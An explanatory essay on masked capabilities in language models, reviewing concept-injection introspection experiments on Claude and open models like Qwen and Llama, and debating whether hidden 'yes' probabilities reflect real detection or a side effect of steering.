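# What hidden capabilities in small language models imply about frontier models

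## What does it mean for a model to have a capability it does not report?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Most people find out what a model can do by asking it questions and reading its replies. But a reply can describe an ability that the model lacks, or wrongly indicate that the model lacks some information or ability. A masked capability is an ability that a model has but that its ordinary answers hide or even contradict.

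Small models are convenient for studying masked capabilities. "Small" here means well below the frontier of the time in size or training compute, usually 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with weights that anyone can download and examine. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, mostly stay on their developers' servers. So when researchers find a hidden capability in a small model, people ask what it implies about frontier models. The main case is concept injection, in which researchers plant a concept in a model's internal state and ask whether the model detects it. Researchers first found the ability to detect injected concepts in Anthropic's Claude models and later, mostly hidden, in an open model with 32 billion parameters.

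### How a model produces an answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at every position, partly by drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the final activation into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

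These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. A high temperature flattens the distribution, and a low one concentrates it on the most likely token. A sampling procedure then picks one token, the program appends it to the input, and the whole model runs again to produce the next one.

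For a yes/no question at T = 1, the odds of "yes" against "no" equal exp(z_yes − z_no), so adding to the logit difference multiplies the odds. If the difference is −4, the probability of "yes" (ignoring all other tokens) is about 1.8%. If something inside the model raises the difference by 2, the odds increase more than sevenfold and the probability of "yes" rises to 12%. Someone who always takes the top token would see "no" in both cases.

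### Three places to look

That example shows that an ability can appear in the text itself (the verbal channel) or in the probabilities behind it. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested grammatical knowledge both ways. They asked models to answer "1" or "2" to say which of two sentences was more correct, for instance one in which Rachelle had bought "that chair" and one in which she had bought "that chairs". They also checked directly whether the model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. Across their tasks, models scored lower in the more demanding format, so a model can rank sentences correctly and still do badly when asked to judge them.

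*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) puts the relation between these places in terms of information. Let Z be the correct answer, R the last activation, S the logits of the candidate answers, and Ẑ the candidate with the highest score. Write H for the uncertainty about Z that remains once one knows something else. Then

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Each step toward a model's written answer can lose information but never add any. In the paper's toy example, a model always picks the same answer, so its text is useless, but the correct answer can be recovered exactly from the other answer's score (its logit). Bad text therefore does not show that the information was lost before the output, or that finding it requires examining the network's middle layers.

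A capability that a model does not report can also show up in its middle layers. The simplest tool for reading them is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it into token predictions, using the step the model normally applies after its last layer. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, Lincroft and colleagues show that the activation at layer 20 on the word "Tower" gives "France" as the top token and "Paris" as the third. For a yes/no question, the lens can show "yes" becoming more likely in the middle layers and then less likely before the end.

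The logit lens is a rough tool. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which proposes a trained replacement, reports that the logit lens favours some tokens over others until the end of the network, and that what it extracts varies across models and layers. A token that ranks high at layer 10 may also lose that rank in later layers.

Researchers can change a model's middle-layer activations as well as read them. One way is to add a steering vector, a direction in activation space that represents a concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes how to compute one. The researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about {concept}", then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts, leaving roughly what is specific to that concept.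 Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the concept. In concept injection, researchers steer the model this way and ask whether it notices anything. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists effectiveness, faithfulness and selectivity among the open problems with steering. For example, a vector meant for one concept may affect other things too.

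### Competence, performance and "trying"

None of this settles when a reading from the logits or the middle layers counts as a capability. Cognitive scientists have faced a similar problem since the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates the distinction so that it does not depend on human "knowledge". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail it despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers constantly warn that a language model may succeed at a task without competence, but hardly ever that it may fail despite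 having competence.

Several things can lower a model's performance without reducing its competence. The task's format may add a demand unrelated to the ability being tested, as when Hu and Frank's models had to answer "1" or "2". The model may also have too little computation. One experimental model, which can repeat an internal processing step many times before answering, had to decide what was too big for some mason jars. It preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Finally, another process inside the network may get in the way. Small networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) can form a general method and still fail on new sums because memorised answers interfere until further training removes them. Of the three, this interference is closest to what people usually mean by a hidden capability.

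The phrase "under ideal conditions" needs limits, though, because with enough freedom to choose the conditions, one could credit a model with nearly any capability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a stricter definition. A model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds over many queries whenever it "tries" to do the task. It tries when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They use the word without making any claim about minds.

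Their test for it is behavioural. The output should change when the part of the input that matters changes, and it should stay put when only the wording does. Tell a model to output 57 whatever the question, then ask it for 23 + 34. It answers correctly, but it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so the success is no evidence of addition. The same test disqualifies a model that answers "yes" to every question about injected concepts. It catches every injection and detects nothing. (A purely behavioural test has limits, as Harding and Sharadin acknowledge, and sometimes one has to look inside.)

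They define the model as the function that ends at the logits, and treat the prompt and the sampling procedure as background conditions. On that view, the model itself produces the jump from 1.8% to 12%, while the unchanged "no" is partly due to the readout. They also accept that conditions can mask an ability. A model behind a perfect filter for harmful text could still produce such text, even though the filtered system could not. Similarly, they think fine-tuning on human preferences mostly changes how often a model tries something and leaves the underlying ability in place.

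Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a problem with their account. If training stopped a model from ever trying a task, whatever the prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. They sketch an amendment that counts only actions practically available to the model. They also treat a fine-tuned model as a different model, though they accept that very light fine-tuning gives indirect evidence about the original. Similar caution seems to be needed when an ability appears only after researchers edit a model's activations. The more they have to change, the weaker the case that the model already had the ability.

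### Decodable, used, reportable

People often confuse three claims about hidden abilities: that someone can decode information from a model, that the model uses it, and that the model can report it.

Decoding usually means training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict three labels describing the capabilities a query requires, and also asked the model for the labels, giving it four worked examples. In 29.6% of 920 queries, the probe got all three labels right and the model's answer did not. The reverse happened in 3.6%. Some of this gap may reflect the probe's training on labelled data made for the task, which helps much more than four examples.

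Better controls narrow what a probe result can mean. For questions about which of two things causes the other, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) says a model "encodes" the answer only if the probe recovers it, the probe also recovers the opposite answer when the researchers reverse the causal direction in a closely matched question, and sham and random probes of the same shape do no better than chance. The paper then measures the gap between what the model encodes and what it reports as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own yes/no probabilities.

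Even a clean probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change it and watch the output. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. Copying the right activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome". *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probing with patching in image models that count objects and found that the results did not always match. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the positions showing the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer at positions where probes found little information about the count.

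Reporting a capability is a further step beyond having it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a model's statement about itself counts as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the statement. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini's account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. A model that has learned from so many human self-descriptions can easily produce a fluent one of its own.

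The opposite failure, in which a model uses information it does not report, may be quite ordinary. *Verbalizable Representations* identifies, for each word in the vocabulary, a direction that makes a Claude model more likely to say that word now or later. The researchers split concept vectors into a part built from a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part made up only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance. Yet when they swapped one concept for another in that part alone, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally strong swap in the remainder. Some of this contrast follows from the method, which picks directions by their effect on output, but its size is still striking.

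Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the plain-language companion, gives a more concrete example. Researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" among the sayable directions. Claude then said the language was French when asked to name it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do that. The model was still using the fact that the text was Spanish, through a route that the edit did not affect.

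### Two hypotheses, and a rule for weighing them

The frontier-only hypothesis holds that a capability exists in frontier models and is absent, not merely hidden, in smaller ones. A single genuine case of a masked capability in a small model refutes this hypothesis for that capability. Such a case also probably makes it more likely that a given frontier model has the capability. A trace that a probe can decode but the model never uses isn't a genuine case, and would refute very little. If a small model's output denies that it has a capability, the capability may still be present.

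How much more likely is a matter for Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds you gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Say you think the odds that your neighbour is at home are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Then you see a light in her kitchen. The light is on 80% of the time when she is in and, because of a timer, 20% of the time when she is out. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 3 and the probability rises to about 57%. If the timer turned the light on every evening, whether or not she was in, the ratio would be 1 and seeing the light would not change the odds.

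The prior often comes from a reference class, the group of cases whose record one uses to set a probability for a new case. A frontier model belongs to many such groups, such as all language models or only the largest, and their records may differ.

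## What did the concept-injection experiments find in frontier and smaller models?

The first published results on concept injection seemed to fit the frontier-only hypothesis. Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first put online in 2025. The two most capable models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. Within months of the paper's release, an independent researcher tried a modified test on a much smaller open model. That model denied any injection in its written answers, but the probability it assigned to "yes" rose slightly when a concept had been injected.

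### The original test on Claude

A model's description of its own state may be entirely made up, as Gemini's account of reading its poem aloud shows. To get around this, Lindsey planted a known state in the model and checked whether the model's report matched it.

Lindsey computed steering vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, such as "dust", "trumpets" and "bread". He began each trial by telling the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so half the time. In a second message, he asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. He added the vector at a single layer, from just before the question in that second message through the model's answer. He repeated this at layers throughout the network and at four strengths, with 50 trials for each combination.

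Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to notice an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because steering pushes a model to talk about the concept anyway, and the model can then infer the injection from its own text. In one trial, a model denied any injection, then corrected itself after writing "amphitheaters" for no reason.

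At the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production Claude models never claimed to notice one, though the true rate of false claims could still be as high as about 3%. The 20% is a rough figure because it comes from about ten successes in 50 trials, and the best result from a large sweep tends to be slightly inflated by luck. But Lindsey got 18% with a second prompt, which invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it had noticed nothing. This result also makes it less likely that the model was claiming an injection just so it could talk about the concept.

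Steering also did not simply make the model more agreeable. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model did not answer "yes" more often. Random vectors were much less effective than concept vectors. Even when they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, the model detected an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

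Many of the failures were plain denials, but some denials also referred to the injected concept. When Lindsey injected "ocean", one answer read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." He counts this as a failure, but allows that the model may have had some awareness of the injection that another process, such as an impulse to refuse, was masking. He had therefore already raised the possibility of a masked capability in the Claude experiments.

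Among the seven production models outside the top two, performance did not closely follow general capability. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants, which share a production model's initial training but have different post-training, meant to minimise refusals. Some of these often claimed injections that had not happened, but the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 made correct identifications considerably more often than they raised false alarms. Base models, which have had no post-training, raised many false alarms, and none made more correct identifications than false alarms.

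Post-training strongly affected the results, but Lindsey warns that the Claude models differ in too many other ways to identify the cause of any gap between them. An older Claude model could have scored low because it lacked the ability or because post-training had made it reluctant to take part. Lindsey ran the tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, so they don't cover that model or later ones.

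### A small model that answers "no"

*Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, published in December 2025 by Theia Pearson-Vogel (known online as vgel), described a version of the test for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. The procedure relies on the key-value cache, where a transformer stores vectors for earlier text at each layer and position so that later positions can use them.

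vgel added a steering vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first user message and a fixed, almost empty reply, and then removed it. Only after that did the model process the question about an injected thought. The text was identical with and without the injection, so the wording could not give it away. Any information about the injection had to come from the vectors stored during the first turn. Finally, vgel started the model's answer with the words "The answer is" and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

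The model would have denied the injection in a chat, but when vgel injected "cat", the probability of "yes" rose from 0.150% to 0.522%. Injecting "bread" raised it only to 0.193%.

vgel then added a document to the prompt. It explained how information from earlier positions reaches later ones in a transformer, told the model that it was wrong to think it could not introspect, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the "cat" injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.757% to 53.1%, and "bread" raised it to 20.2%. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions had almost no effect.

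To check whether the prompt's length was responsible, vgel replaced the document with meaningless Latin filler of the same length. Injecting "cat" then raised the probability of "yes" from 0.020% to 4.2%, a much smaller rise in percentage points than with the document. But the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" about 220-fold with the filler, compared with about 150-fold with the document. For this one concept, the document led to more "yes" answers mainly because the probability of "yes" was already higher before injection. An early run with nine concepts gives better evidence that the document's content matters. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that injection with the filler raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 4.8%, about a sixfold increase in the odds, compared with about an 80-fold increase with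 the document.

### Why sampling missed it

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) expanded the post into a full study with nine concepts, ten random seeds and, in the latest version, 24 prompts. With an accurate description of the injection but no extra document, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. With the document on introspection, it was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

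Suppose someone had looked for the smaller effect by collecting written answers and counting them. A standard formula gives the number of samples needed in each condition to tell two proportions apart:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is 0.002 and p₂ is 0.003. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (two-sided), and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The first factor is about 7.84, the term in square brackets is about 0.005, and the denominator is one millionth. The test therefore needs about 39,000 answers with an injection and as many without.

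Lindsey used 50 trials per setting. Fifty answers from Qwen under the default prompt would most likely contain no "yes", with or without injection, so the ability would look absent. Reading the probability directly avoids this problem because each run gives the exact chance of "yes". With the document in the prompt, sampling about 20 answers per condition would be enough to see the effect.

On its own, though, a shift from 0.2% to 0.3% is weak evidence of an ability, because almost any change to a network's activations will move its output probabilities a little. The default prompt is nearly useless for detecting injections, since a "yes" is only 1.5 times as likely with an injection as without. With the document, a "yes" is about 50 times as likely, and this larger effect makes the small one worth taking seriously.

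The researchers also replaced the concept vectors with random noise of the same size. Averaged over 16 of the prompts, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, while the concept vectors raised it by 21.1 points. So the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the result. The explanation is less clear, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses whether such detection is anything more than sensitivity to irregularity.

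### Twenty-four prompts

The 24 prompts combine four descriptions of the injection with six choices of document. One description is accurate, and one falsely tells the model that the researchers have fine-tuned its weights. A vague one asks, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?", and a poetic one asks whether anything is echoing. The six choices are the document on introspection, Latin filler, a lyrical text about attention, cheerful advice on balcony gardening, a short history of introspection in human psychology, and no document at all.

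Pearson-Vogel and colleagues score each prompt by balanced accuracy, the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one. With the default prompt, these probabilities are 0.3% and 99.8%, so the score is almost exactly 50%, the same as guessing. Adding the document on introspection raises the score to about 70%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that scores under the accurate description ranged from 42% to 70%, depending on the document. A score below 50% means that the injection made "yes" less likely. This happened with the lyrical text, for which vgel and colleagues report that the probability of "yes" fell from 46.9% to 30.2%.

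Surprisingly, the vague question scored highest, between 68% and 84% whichever document came with it. It may be an easier question, because a model with "cat" active in its stored vectors has a salient concept and could answer "yes" without detecting the injection. The 70% under the accurate description seems to me more relevant to the claim that a model can detect an injection.

### What the middle layers show

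The logit lens suggests that the written answer understates what the model has computed. The steering covers only layers 21 to 42 of the first turn, but little sign of "yes" appears in the second turn until about layer 48. With the document on introspection, the probability of "yes" after an injection then climbs to nearly 100% around layers 58 to 62. It drops sharply in the last two or three layers, to 39.9% at the output.

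vgel noticed a smaller rise in the same late layers when there was no injection, so the height of the peak exaggerates how well the model can tell the two cases apart. The gap between the two curves is a better guide. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer several explanations for the final drop, including post-training that discourages claims of unusual abilities, but they test none of them.

### Naming the concept

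Qwen could not name the injected concept unaided. Even when vgel began Qwen's answer with a statement that a thought had been injected, the probability of "cat" as the next word stayed below about 0.5% at every layer. The later study therefore gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, plus "no injection", and asked for the right number. The researchers shuffled the list for every trial and read the model's choice at layer 62, before the final drop.

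They measured success by mutual information, which is how much the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept:

I = Σ P(c, g) log₂ [P(c, g) / (P(c) P(g))]

The sum runs over every pairing of an injected concept c with a choice g. Random choices give 0 bits, and perfect ones give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Each bit is equivalent to halving the list of candidates. With the accurate description and the document on introspection, Qwen reached 1.05 bits. Its best result was 1.66 bits, with the poetic description and the history of human introspection.

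The steering had ended and the numbers changed from trial to trial, so a simple push towards cat-related words could not have produced the right digit. Information about the injected concept must have survived in the stored vectors. But accuracy varied widely between concepts. In the 1.05-bit condition, the model gave the right answer 99.7% of the time for "programming" and 95.6% for "truth", partly because it also favoured those two when the researchers had injected something else. It picked "cats" only 0.4% of the time after a "cats" injection. Averaged over the nine concepts, the model assigned the right answer a probability of about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

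How well a model detects a concept therefore doesn't always match how well it identifies it. The model detected "cat" well when asked vgel's yes/no question, but almost never chose it from the list. Conversely, identification was best under prompts where the yes/no answers were no better than chance. The researchers chose the nine concepts partly for how well the model detected them, so they are not a random sample.

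### Two larger open models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with three seeds each. Both accuracy columns below show results for prompts with the accurate description of the injection, and the last column gives each model's best result under any prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, no document | Accuracy, document on introspection | Most information about the concept |
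|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% | 1.66 bits |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% | 0.92 bits |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% | 1.19 bits |

With no document, an injection raised Llama's probability of "yes" by about 50 percentage points, so ordinary sampling would have revealed the effect quickly. The document that helped the 32B model made Llama less accurate, mainly because Llama now answered "yes" 97% of the time without an injection. Its 37.9% accuracy implies that it answered "yes" about 73% of the time with one, so the injection now made "yes" less likely.

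The 72B Qwen model seemed almost unable to detect injections without a document, but scored between 79% and 94% with any of the five documents, even the one with gardening advice. This may help explain a conflict in the literature, since *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports no effect for the same model in a different set-up. Testing all three models with the default prompt would suggest that only Llama had the ability, while testing them with the document on introspection would suggest that only the two Qwen models did. A failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, though reporting only the best result from 24 prompts will somewhat overstate a model's ability.

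### Comparing the two protocols

Qwen's 39.9% and Claude's 20% measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't mean the small model did better.

| | Lindsey | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | One layer, still active during the answer | Layers 21 to 42, removed before the question |
| Measurement | Written answers, graded by another model | Probabilities of the next word |
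| Naming | Free, in the same answer | Choice from a list, in a separate test |
| Main result | About 20% detected and correctly named | 39.9% probability of "yes" |
| Without injection | No false positives in 100 trials | 0.8% probability of "yes" |

Removing the steering before the question makes the test harder, since the vector can no longer influence the answer directly, but offering a list makes it easier. Lindsey also required the model to detect the concept and name it in one coherent answer, whereas the 39.9% figure covers only detection.

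In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran Lindsey's protocol on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but named only 13.9% of the concepts correctly. Llama detected 31.7% and named 12.9%. These figures exclude incoherent answers. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the 30 to 50 trials without one. When Lederman and Mahowald switched off the steering before Qwen began its answer, it named far fewer concepts correctly.

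Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that introspective access is not exclusive to frontier models. The evidence on detection supports this if "introspective access" means only that a model's answer depends on whether there was an injection. That evidence comes from more than one model and includes models' answers as well as hidden probabilities. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which found a baseline detection rate of 10.8%, with no false positives, for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles both images and text reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, and never reported an injection when there was none.

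The evidence is thinner for Lindsey's full standard, which includes naming the concept freely. The 32B Qwen model did not meet it. The 8B model named the concept in 3.3% of trials, less often than when the researchers steered it and asked for the first word that came to mind. Among the models in that study that followed the word-association prompt, only Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts than when given that prompt. This sign of the fuller ability in one small model weakens the hypothesis that only frontier models can name injected concepts, but does not yet clearly refute it.

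The second inference is vgel and colleagues' suggestion that Claude's 20% may be a lower bound on the signal inside the model. This is quite plausible for detection, partly because Lindsey's 20% leaves out every trial in which Claude detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald also found a hidden signal in their two large models. In trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its level without an injection. Lindsey published no such readings for Claude, so the inference depends on Claude resembling these open models. For naming, the 20% could be too high, because the steering vector was still active while Claude generated its answer.

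## Is the hidden signal the capability or a side effect of the test?

Adding a vector to a model's activations disturbs everything the model computes afterwards. When an injection makes "yes" more likely, the model may have detected it, or the disturbance may just have reduced the model's confidence in "no". In the second case, the rise in Qwen's hidden probabilities would be a side effect of the test and reveal almost nothing about frontier models. Other critics grant that models notice something, but suggest that a model may notice an injection without identifying the concept, or notice that something is odd without recognizing that anyone changed its activations.

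### A push towards "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested the simplest version of this worry on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought and measured how far the injection moved the logit difference between "yes" and "no":

Δ = (z_yes − z_no) with injection − (z_yes − z_no) without injection

They then made the same injections while asking questions whose answer is obviously "no", such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. In a model that detects injections, Δ should be large for the first question and close to zero for the others.

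The injection made "yes" more likely by about the same amount on the introspection question as on the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. On average, the shift on the introspection question differed from the shift on the factual questions by −0.006 logits, give or take 0.033.

*Introspection or entropy?* (Sridharan, 2026) ran a similar comparison on 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths. Sridharan subtracted the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. The difference averaged +0.013 logits across the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163.

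Individual models differed widely from that average. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14, so the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by a factor about 63 times larger on the detection question than on the factual ones. Llama-3B scored +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. An average near zero across models refutes little, because nobody claims that every open model can detect injections. The scores also average over all depths, while Lindsey's best results came from one region of the network. The spread is still a good reason to distrust a rise in "yes" until someone has run control questions on the same model.

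Sridharan attributes much of the spread to how confident the model was before the injection. On this account, injection shrinks the logit difference towards zero. In the simplest case, it multiplies the difference by a factor k between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, a difference of −10 rises by 5 logits to −5, while a difference of −2 rises by only 1 to −1. Two questions can then shift by very different amounts just because the model was more confident in one answer than the other.

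To tell compression from a push towards "yes", Sridharan reversed the questions, asking whether this was a control trial with no injection and whether the Earth is round. A push should make "yes" more likely for the round Earth, while compression should make it less likely. In Qwen-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-235B, the obvious "yes" answers moved towards "no", as expected under compression. In Gemma-1B and Mistral-123B, they moved towards "yes". After an injection, Qwen-14B became more likely to say that there had been none. Sridharan is unsure why the models differ so much, but finds a clearer pattern in individual questions, where large differences between "yes" and "no" tend to shrink, whichever answer is favoured.

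### The arithmetic of the controls

Lindsey had already tried factual questions, as had Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, and both studies found almost no effect. Lindsey counted Claude's answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured Qwen's probabilities on 16 questions with a clear "no" answer and eight with a clear "yes". Under the accurate description of the injection, those probabilities moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. Sridharan objects that answers and probabilities are the wrong measure, because a probability close to zero hardly moves even when the logits move a lot.

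With the document on introspection, injection raised Qwen's average probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. That corresponds to a shift of about 4.4 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 81. The same shift looks very different from other starting points:

| Probability of "yes" before | After a shift of 4.4 logits |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.08% |
| 0.0025% | 0.2% |
| 0.8% | 40% |
| 50% | 98.8% |

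If Qwen's probability of answering "yes" to a factual question starts at 0.0025% or less, the full shift would raise it by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report the starting probabilities for these questions only as roughly 0%, so they could be that low. Questions with a clear "yes" answer can't reveal the shift either, because their probability of "yes" has no room to rise. An appendix plots the shifts in logits, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue from probabilities and give no logit figures for the controls in the text, so Sridharan's objection is correct on this point.

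Other controls in the same study are more informative. They include six questions with no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Qwen's probability of answering "yes" to these starts at around 50%, and a general push of 4.4 logits toward "yes" would raise it to almost 99%. The probabilities moved by at most 8 points, so a general push of that size seems unlikely, provided that each question starts near 50% and not just the average.

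Compression also fails to explain the rise in "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. It would have to shrink the logit difference from −4.8 to −0.4, less than a tenth of its original size. The same shrinkage would raise the probability of "yes" on a factual question from 0.001% to about 27%, and would lower a "yes" at 99.999% to about 73%. The measured probabilities showed no changes that large.

Compression also can't move the probability of "yes" across 50%, because kd has the same sign as d. Qwen2.5-72B's balanced accuracy with the document on introspection was 88.6%. That score is the average of the probability of "no" without an injection and the probability of "yes" with one. Neither can exceed 100%, so both must have been at least 77.2%, which means the injection moved the model from a fairly confident "no" to a fairly confident "yes". Compression does fit one puzzling result in Llama-3.3-70B,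 where the probability of "yes" with the document fell from 97% to about 73% after an injection.

Injection disturbs some unrelated answers even in the 32B Qwen model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included four control questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection shifted the answers to these by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions it shifted them more than the answer to the introspection question. Injection seems to disturb answers that the model is unsure of, and its answer about injected thoughts could be one of those. But with the document on introspection, the rise on the introspection question was 39.1 points, more than on any control question.

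### Tests that a push cannot pass

The comparison with random noise avoids the problem with probabilities because the question and the starting point both stay the same. Noise had almost no effect on average. In the one condition where it raised "yes" noticeably, by 10.9 points, the concept vectors raised it by 45.1. However, a random vector may disturb a network less than an equally large vector in a direction the network uses, so the concept vectors could still be raising "yes" through some broader disruption that noise doesn't cause.

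One of the Qwen researchers also replied to Sridharan in the comments on *Introspection or entropy?*. Sridharan left the steering on while the model answered, whereas in the Qwen study steering ended before the question. The researcher argued that active steering adds a lot of noise to the logits and makes the concept's name more likely in any context. Sridharan calls the second effect "concept leakage" and uses it to explain how a model can name the concept without identifying it.

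Neither leakage nor a push towards "yes" can explain how Qwen picked the right number from a shuffled list after the steering had ended. Its choices carried at least 0.52 bits of information about the concept under all 24 prompts. Detection and identification also tended to rise together across those prompts (correlation 0.68), which suggests that they depend on something in common. In the two larger models, the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant.

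Another way to avoid the problem is to ask the model where the injection was instead of asking a yes/no question, because a general push towards "yes" doesn't favour any one location. Victor Godet devised a test of this kind in 2025, and Hahami and colleagues adapted it. They show the model several numbered sentences, inject a concept while the model processes one of them, and ask which sentence has the injected thought. They repeat this with the injection at each position, so a model that always picks sentence 1 scores no better than chance.

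When choosing among five sentences, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was correct about 88% of the time at the best layer and injection strength, compared with 20% for guessing. This appears to be the same model whose yes/no answers showed no sign of detection. Its activations held information about the injection that its yes/no answers did not use, so the failed yes/no test was poor evidence that the model lacked the ability.

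The 88% is a best case, however. In a version with ten sentences, the model averaged 16.8% over all the layers and strengths tested, against 10% for guessing. Hahami and colleagues also injected two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths, so always choosing the same position would score exactly 50%. The Llama model scored 100% at its best setting but averaged 44.1%, so at some settings it responded to the difference in strength but tended to choose the weaker injection.

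Another limit of the localisation test is that the model could pass by choosing whichever sentence seems most unusual, and a sentence full of typos would also seem unusual. Passing shows that the model can tell the sentences apart by a difference in its activations, but not that it recognises the difference as an injection.

### A push that depends on the question

Lederman and Mahowald checked for the same side effect in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked 20 factual questions under injection, with 750 trials per question. For almost every question that the models had answered "no" without injection, they answered "yes" in less than 3% of trials with it. Lederman and Mahowald also examined these trials with the logit lens, which answers Sridharan's complaint about probabilities. At most layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" stayed at or below its normal level. Injection therefore did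 not seem to push these two large models toward "yes" in general, as it did the 8B Llama.

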